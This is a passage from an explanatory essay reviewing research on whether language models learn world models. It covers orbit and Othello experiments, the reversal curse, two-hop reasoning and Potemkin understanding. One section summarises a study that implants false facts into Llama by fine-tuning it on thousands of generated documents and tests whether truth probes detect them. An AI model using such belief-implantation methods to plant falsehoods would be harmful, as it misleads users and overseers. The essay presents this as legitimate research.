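This explanation also suggests that the shortest-route model could know every street and still do badly on the distinction test. If it had also learned that the taxis in its data never take the long way round, it would give many legal turns a very low probability. The compression result is harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same however the taxi got there. Even so, a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would count as a failure, because the two values fall on either side of the test's threshold.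 The researchers tried other thresholds, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't need one.

### From orbits to gravity

A stricter test is whether a model can use what it has learned for a related task. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses, but Newton's laws also let them calculate forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

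Researchers simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of these tokens, 20 billion tokens in total. The model predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999.

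Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true forces at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of about 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a simple formula that fit its predictions well. Symbolic regression returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include distance. To check that the method could find the right law, the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic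 regression recovered Newton's law from that predictor's output in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it didn't learn Newton's law. All five samples were random draws from the same fine-tuned model's predictions on the same test set. If those predictions follow no simple formula, a search for one will pick up accidental patterns that differ from sample to sample.

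The task was also partly unfair, because a planet's mass barely affects its own path, so the transformer could not work out m₂ from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect how the bodies move. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is also wrong.

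### What the model carries over to a new task

Any set of examples fits many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit. Vafa and colleagues argue that if a model has learned how a world works, it should favour rules that depend on the state of that world. They call their test of this an inductive-bias probe, although it works differently from the probes that read a model's activations.

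For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the model to predict the labels from 100 sequences of moves, then collected its predictions for other sequences. They did this 100 times with new labels. If the model generalises by board, two orders of play that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and different boards should often get different ones. Two scores measure this:

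R-IB = how often predictions agree for two inputs with the same state

D-IB = 1 − (how often predictions agree for two inputs with different states)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always predicted 0 would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB, so a good model must score well on both.

A transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. A transformer with random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same fine-tuning, so pretraining left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second.

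Despite these scores, pretraining may still have taught the transformer something about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned both transformers to predict which colour had more discs. The pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The random labels may explain part of the difference between the two tests. A learner that can distinguish similar boards from different ones would predict similar labels for similar boards, which lowers its D-IB when the labels are random. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853 and its R-IB fell to 0.578.

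Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same prediction if the same moves were legal on both. Its D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs, compared with 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. Similarly, when they fine-tuned models to draw the board, the models often got some of the discs wrong, but the legal moves on the board they drew were still exactly right.

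A simpler example helps show why this might happen. A walker stands on a line of five positions, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place.

| Position | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right |
| 2, 3 or 4 | left, stay, right |
| 5 | left, stay |

Whether the walker is at 2, 3 or 4 makes no difference to predicting the next token. The position matters one step later, because a step left from 2 leads to the end of the line and a step left from 3 doesn't. The transformer partly merged these three positions. Its D-IB was 0.626 for pairs of positions with the same legal tokens and 0.710 for other pairs.

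Every model's top predictions on this line were always legal, but "stay" is legal everywhere, so a model that always predicted "stay" would have scored the same.

The merging is compatible with the results of Shai and colleagues, whose transformers represented hidden states differently even when those states made the same next token likely. The two experiments measured different things. A model can keep a distinction in its activations because it will need it later, yet rely more on which next tokens are legal when it learns a new task from a few examples.

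### Did the tokens cause the failure?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to how the 2025 experiment sorted positions into bins to make tokens. Neighbouring bins were only about two million kilometres apart, a small distance in a solar system. But each bin was given a random embedding, so at the start of training the embeddings of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the sun. The model had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

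Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained model's embeddings and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. The recovered positions were in roughly the right order, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. They call this a "deal breaker", because a model can't calculate gravity if it can't work out distances. That conclusion may be too strong. The model's predictions were off by far less than a quarter of an orbit, so some part of its computation clearly distinguished nearby positions. Liu and colleagues accept that the model could have stored the map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

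To find out when a good map emerges, they used a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes this error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data reduces it by a factor of about 2.2. With more bins, each one appears less often in the data, so the model has less evidence about where it belongs. Longer embeddings helped only up to a length of about eight numbers.

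The formula fits very well for 64 to 1,024 bins and up to about 100,000 tokens, but it fails far outside that range. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an error of about one ten-millionth, but the orbit model's error was 0.14. Orbits are also harder to predict than a swinging point, but progress slowed sharply even for the swinging point when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. The formula supports their advice to use fewer bins, but it can't be used to work out how much data the orbit model would have needed.

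Another solution is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this had worked less well in the 2025 study. Liu and colleagues think this is because errors build up when a model continues an orbit from its own predictions. A small error can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. With tokens, every prediction has to land in one of the bins, which limits how much errors can grow.

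They therefore trained the model to predict the true next position from past positions with random noise added. This taught it to correct errors in its input. With the right amount of noise, the model that used numbers predicted better than the one that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

That model still didn't learn Newton's law. When its input included up to 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. The model seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. When the researchers limited its input to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

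A model that sees only two positions needs the force because it has too few points to fit an ellipse directly. For a short time step Δ, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δ² × (acceleration)

In these data, the acceleration points towards the sun and has strength 1/r². Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2. Without gravity, it would move to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, so the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle.

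Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can come to represent gravitational force by learning to predict positions, so the 2025 result is not a general limit on transformers. But they accept that accurate prediction isn't enough. Besides fixing the tokens, they had to restrict the model's input to get Newton's law, and they knew which restriction to choose because they already knew the law. The model that fitted ellipses also made better predictions than the Newtonian one, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the model with the less precise representation of force.

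Their solution might not work on the original data. Their planets all orbited suns of the same mass, but the suns in the 2025 experiment varied in mass. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a model limited to two positions could not make good predictions on the 2025 data. They also relied on linear probes, while the 2025 study set a stricter test by requiring the model to use the force in a new task.

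### The same facts in a different exercise

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) kept the data the same and changed the model's task. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states, in which actions lead from one state to another according to a rule. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" leads from 1 to 2. They left 5% of the transitions out of training, and each missing one followed from the rule and the transitions the model saw.

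In the usual training, the model saw every state along a path before predicting the next one. It learned all the transitions in the training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training didn't help.

Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the states in the middle, so the model saw only the starting state and the actions and had to predict where they led. It now got the missing transitions right about 96% of the time for three kinds of rule: that two actions undo each other, that their order doesn't matter, and that one action has the same effect as two others in a row.

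When the model can see every state, it can memorise each transition separately, and nothing in the loss links "left" to "right". When the middle states are hidden, it has to compute each one internally and apply the next action to the result. Detkov and Thomson think this encourages the model to combine what it has learned about different transitions.

Even then, the models drew mainly the most direct conclusions. A model trained on paths of two actions correctly predicted 95% of the missing transitions that followed directly from the training data. Its accuracy fell to 49% on transitions that required it to infer another missing one first, and to 15% on those that required a further round of inference. Training on paths of four actions raised the 49% to 95%. But no version learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the paths were long enough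 to show it.

They also fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on family relations taken from Wikidata, with the people renamed. One version of the text had sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They then tested whether the models could name grandparents they had not been told about. Models trained on the first version almost never could, while those trained on the second were right 73% of the time.

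The second kind of sentence nearly gives away the answer, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed such paths from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, while accuracy with the usual training stayed at zero. Ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence, and writers often skip steps that a reader can fill in, so pretraining on the web probably includes some of the practice that helped here.

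### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the model learns the same concept in several separate pieces, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind them.

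Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred such networks by choosing the pictures they liked, and one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the usual way to reproduce that skull, and the two pictures look identical.

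The networks are very different inside. The one from Picbreeder represents the skull's left-right symmetry early on and uses the same information for both sides. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the picture from irregular patches that become symmetric only in the last layer, and changing one of its weights distorts the whole skull.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of this. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later versions inherited the symmetry. The trained network was instead trained to reproduce the finished picture from the start. A language model is similarly trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might learn a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it learns a general one.

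The trained network looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined single neurons. Its features might have been spread over many neurons, so they also looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, and the disorder remained. A more serious problem is that the network had only one skull to learn, so learning that skulls are symmetric would be of little use to it. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, though they think it might also just produce more fragments.

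Their examples from language models are suggestive but few. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage in the training data could have corrected the answers without removing the fractures, as the identical skulls show. If so, correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, and it can be tested only with evidence from inside the models.

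The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Researchers found many separate rules in Othello-GPT and in the arithmetic of language models, which fits it well. But Claude 3.5 Haiku reused one addition feature in sums, tables and citations, and a fractured model should not show that kind of reuse. The small network that learned modular addition also ended up with a single method after conventional training. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training loss to encourage unified representations, but it also treats success at modular arithmetic after grokking as strong evidence of a good representation.

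*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect less entanglement in large models. Suppose a text depends on ten independent factors, each with ten possible values. A model that gave every combination its own dimension would need ten billion dimensions, but one that represented each factor separately would need at most a hundred. The paper argues that large models have so much to represent in a limited space that training pushes them extremely hard toward separate representations. This would help keep unrelated concepts apart, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning the same concept twice.

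### From small models to language models

Most of these experiments used small models trained on a single kind of data. Their results are easy to interpret because the researchers know the true rule and all of the training data. But a large language model is trained on physics textbooks as well as lists of numbers. The orbit model had to infer gravity from positions alone, whereas a language model's training data states Newton's law many times. The question for a language model is therefore whether it uses the law when a problem calls for it.

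The 2024 study tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But different clues can leave the same possibilities open. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" fixes the same seating as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3". GPT-4 accepted the same further statements after two equivalent sets of clues only 21% of the time, and the best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. So models trained on ordinary text, at least those from that period, could also give good answers without treating equivalent clues consistently.

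In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested three more recent models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on gravity. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. They described the planet and its sun but called the forces only "outcomes", and asked the model to predict the missing ones. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on them produced simpler formulas than it had for the orbit model, perhaps because this experiment used fewer solar systems.

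The numbers are enough to find the law. In the researchers' sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives about 0.0212. The next known outcome gives the same product. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can estimate every missing value by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

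The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to identify gravity or identified it and then made mistakes over hundreds of calculations. Labeling the outcomes as forces in the prompt would help separate these explanations. The test was also small, and newer models might do better. But Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in all three models' training data, and that didn't ensure they would apply it to a planet and a sun when the prompt didn't mention force.

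## When a model is taught a new fact, what does it learn?

When a commercial language model answers a question correctly, it is usually hard to tell whether the model worked out the answer or saw it in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a fact, training a model on it, and asking questions whose answers follow from the fact but don't appear in the training text. In these experiments, models have failed at inferences that seem trivial to a person and succeeded at some that seem much harder.

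### From "A is B" to "B is A"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short descriptions of fictitious celebrities. For 30 celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact in the first two groups came in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The researchers then asked the model about the first two groups in both directions.

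| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Scoring partly explains the 50%, since a description is harder to match word for word than a name. It doesn't explain the zeros, because when a question contained the description of someone from the first group, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the same data. Other model sizes, a Llama model and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents gave the same result.

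Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time, but when asked for the celebrity child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without such privacy training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

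The models can infer "B is A" when the prompt states "A is B", so the problem is in what they store during training. When the prompt included "A is B" and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model gave the reverse at least 96% of the time.

For a sentence with a name A followed by a description B, the loss is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A)

where p(B | A) is the probability of the description given the name. The second term rewards the model for producing the description after the name, but no term contains p(A | B). Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the sentence may change the model's representation of the name so that it carries information about the description. It would make sense to change the representation of the description as well, but that would not lower the loss on this sentence. In principle, the name is still recoverable. A system could go through all the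 names it knows and pick the one that makes the description most probable, but a model that answers directly doesn't carry out that search.

If the fact is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to search for the name, because attention can copy it from the earlier tokens to where the answer goes. Pretraining also trains models to do this, because documents often mention the same person in both orders.

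Adding the missing term helps, as we would expect if its absence causes the failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Training a model to predict tokens hidden anywhere in a sentence from the text on both sides also adds the term. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which is trained this way, and 0% for Llama. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies a newer family of models that also learn by filling in hidden tokens.

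*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such objectives work only if training makes the model predict the name itself. Even then, probes suggested that the model had stored the two directions separately. A model trained this way answers correctly in both directions without learning that the two sentences express the same fact.

Changing the training data can also help, without changing the objective. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a data recipe they call an "identity bridge" to raise a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts this way, so predicting text from left to right doesn't make reversal impossible.

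### Memorised but out of reach

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact even when the question doesn't reverse it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch, with 540 passes over the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

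The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly and could learn the answers for the people in the fine-tuning data, but it got only 9.7% of the answers right for everyone else. Larger models and longer training didn't help, but more varied biographies did.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
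| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, the same order for everyone | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by probing the model's activations for each person's employer at different points in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from everything that came before it, including the date of birth and the university. A question that contains only Anya's name gives it none of those cues. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies, the probe could read the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

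The training loss explains the difference. The model can predict an employer that always comes fifth without linking it to the name, but when the employer sometimes comes first, the name is the only clue. Consistent with this, the model trained on single biographies did best on dates of birth, which always came right after the name, and got 33% of them right.

When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on several biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, and only one biography of each of the others, the model also became much better at answering questions about those others. It seems to have learned a general way of storing facts about people, which it also used for those with a single biography.

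The result also depended on when the model saw the questions. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Adding the same questions afterwards didn't work, because the model had already stored the facts in a form it couldn't learn to retrieve through fine-tuning.

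Berglund and colleagues also worded each fact in 30 different ways, but always in the same order. Their models could answer new questions that followed that order but none that reversed it. So varying the training text seems to help a model use a fact only in the ways that the text covers.

### Combining two facts

A model that knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing should be able to say where Russ's spouse was born. This is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts that share a link, here Hay. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught 693 such pairs of invented facts to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, as examples of the task. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop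 questions for the other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. If they could write out their reasoning first, they also did well on the two-hop questions. But when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled among the questions.

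The order in which the model stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the zero accuracy. A model runs through its layers once for each token, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up Hay's birthplace. If the facts were in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the right order by training the first fact of each pair only in the early layers and the second only in later ones, but this didn't help.

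The models did better if both facts were in the prompt or had always appeared in the same training document. In the second case, they may have learned to link Russ directly to Showing, without going through Hay.

Models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. In one of 17 datasets, Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's is Scala. It was then asked directly who created Nadia's favourite language. No document had connected Nadia with the creator of Scala, so the model had to combine the new fact with what it already knew about Scala. Across all the datasets, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it was correct on roughly a third of the questions it could have answered.

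Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce the link, "Hay", as an output, but the model needs "Hay" as an input to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the two representations are incompatible. Written reasoning solves the problem because once the model has written "Hay", it can read the word as an input.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea on three models with seven or eight billion weights. For example, a model is fine-tuned on the new fact that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, then asked to name the head of state of her country of citizenship. The fine-tuned models answered about 30% of such questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, they had answered slightly more than half of the corresponding questions about the original facts correctly. In a quarter to a half of the failures, the models gave the intermediate answer,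 such as "Japan", instead of the final one.

Shi then took the activations at the end of phrases like "the country she is a citizen of" and checked whether they were closer to the activations for the new country's name or the old one's. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the model finishes using this information, they were closer to the new country's in 38% of cases, up from 23% before fine-tuning. So although the model had learned to say "Japan", its activations for the phrase still mostly represented the old country.

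When Shi replaced those activations with the ones for the new country, accuracy on one version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the second step still works if it gets the right input.

This suggests a different way to teach the fact. Shi adds a term to the loss,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the list of activations at the end of "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and e is the list for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Another term keeps the corresponding phrases for other people as they were. With both terms, the models answered 62% to 71% of the questions, more than they had managed with their original facts. But the extra training acts on phrases very similar to those in the test questions. The result shows how to prepare a fact for one kind of use, and other uses might need their own preparation.

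It also doesn't explain every failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models often retrieved the link but didn't use it in their later layers. Some failures may also disappear in larger models. Balesni and colleagues found signs that, for real facts, the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning shrinks as models get larger, although larger models may also have memorised more of the answers.

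### A city identified by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that no sentence in its fine-tuning data states. One would expect this to be even harder than reversing a single sentence, which models do badly. The paper fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", which was Paris. One document might say that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, which fits a whole circle of places on the globe. Each unknown place had about 5,000 documents, with random errors added to the distances. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away from it, so no document compared City 50337 with Paris or anywhere nearby.

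When asked which city the number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, without writing any reasoning. They could also use the answer. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. This is a kind of two-hop question, because the model has to identify where the city is before it can choose the food.

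In another task, the models saw only inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names, and could often write down the definition, such as x + 14. They could also work out the input from an output, although they had been trained only in the other direction. An arbitrary link between a name and a film has no rule to invert, but Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply here because the models had learned a simple rule and already knew from pretraining how to invert such rules.

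The city task probably works for a related reason. The easiest way to lower the loss on thousands of distances at once may be to make the representation of "City 50337" resemble that of Paris. If so, whatever the model knows about Paris, including its food, would also apply to the new name, an effect Shi had to add deliberately for Japan. Treutlein and colleagues couldn't check this explanation because they trained the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had no access to the models' activations.

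Their models were also unreliable. They did poorly on more complicated functions and when the training data mixed two functions without naming either, though in the second case they still did better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

### Learning from the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model facts in its prompt with fine-tuning it on them. Using the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, they tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred the right name for a description over three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing. It always preferred names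 it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description said.

On logical arguments about nonsense words, the prompt also gave much better results than fine-tuning. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did give results above chance, perhaps because in some arguments word associations also suggest the right conclusion.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on the larger dataset did about as well as the one with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. The added conclusions all followed from the original documents, and the model could already draw them, but ordinary training on the documents didn't make it do so.

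The prompt isn't always better than training. Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of their documents in a prompt, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. They didn't let it write out any reasoning, and they chose their tasks to show what fine-tuning can do, so the comparison favours fine-tuning. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises along with the two they need. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. A prompt seems to work best for drawing conclusions from a few explicit statements, while training can collect weak evidence from thousands of documents.

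### How firmly do implanted facts hold?

Most of these experiments taught facts in a sentence or two, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents for each fact. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed them with as many ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The facts were false, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so a model that adopted them had to go against what it had learned before.

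Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They compared their documents with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights associated with a particular fact.

The researchers first tested whether the model used the false fact when nobody asked about it. One such fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents usually applied the false fact, and so did models that had it in their prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The documents were based on long descriptions that included some of the fact's consequences, so the models may have learned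 some of these consequences from the text instead of inferring them. Training on rewordings of one such description worked less well than training on varied documents, which is consistent with the biography experiment.

The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling them that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often stopped asserting it, while those trained on the documents mostly continued to assert it. Extra thinking time made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

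Holding on to a false fact is a doubtful sign of understanding. The model had surely read thousands of recipes that contradicted it, and someone who understood baking would use them. The model's prior knowledge interfered more with the least plausible facts, but not consistently. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

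Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the activations using probes trained to separate true from false statements. The probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except when the implanted fact was among the most implausible. For a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, even on topics they hadn't been trained on. They missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five invented events dated before. So an implanted fact was hardest to tell from a genuine one when little or nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted it.

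A difference in the activations doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false. The generated documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

### Why some facts become usable

Models mostly succeeded in two kinds of cases. In the first, the training text made the model predict something that depended on the same connection as the later question, as the shuffled biographies, reversed texts and added inferences all did. In the second, training tied a new name to something the model already knew well, such as Scala or Paris, and the model could then apply its other knowledge of that thing to the new name. When both facts were new and each appeared in only one role, models could repeat them but do little else with them, at least without writing out their reasoning.

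Lampinen and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which no document states the answer but the surrounding facts support it. They built an encyclopedia of 110 real-world categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some of these facts. With ordinary words in their place, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to connect eagles to birds. The researchers acknowledge that this could still be association rather than logic. When the training text gave only the larger group a category belonged to, the model was poor at working out the category's other properties, even with the documents in its prompt.

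These results suggest that a model's understanding of a stored fact is a matter of degree. State-of-the-world understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz call it, requires a model to connect two things even when a text describes one of them without naming it. A model fails that test on a fact it was taught in only one order, but often passes it on a fact it has seen in many contexts.

Pretraining supplies many contexts for famous people and places. But Golovneva and colleagues point out that words and names in text follow Zipf's law: a few are very common and most are rare. As a result, many facts appear only a few times, and in only one direction, even in trillions of tokens. A model trained on most of the web can have little more evidence for a fact like the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son than a model fine-tuned on a single sentence stating it.

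## What do right answers and strange errors show?

An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but a student who passes it usually understands much of the rest. Developers give language models many of the same exams and often draw the same conclusion when a model passes. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this conclusion depends on models misunderstanding things in the same ways people do. If models misunderstand in other ways, they could pass the exam without understanding the subject.

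### Keystone questions

People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one or two questions.

To make this exact, Mancoridis and colleagues write X for the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a set of questions S ⊆ X, with none to spare, such that

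if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Every human misunderstanding gets at least one keystone question wrong, so a person who gets them all right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose that people could misunderstand haikus in only two ways:

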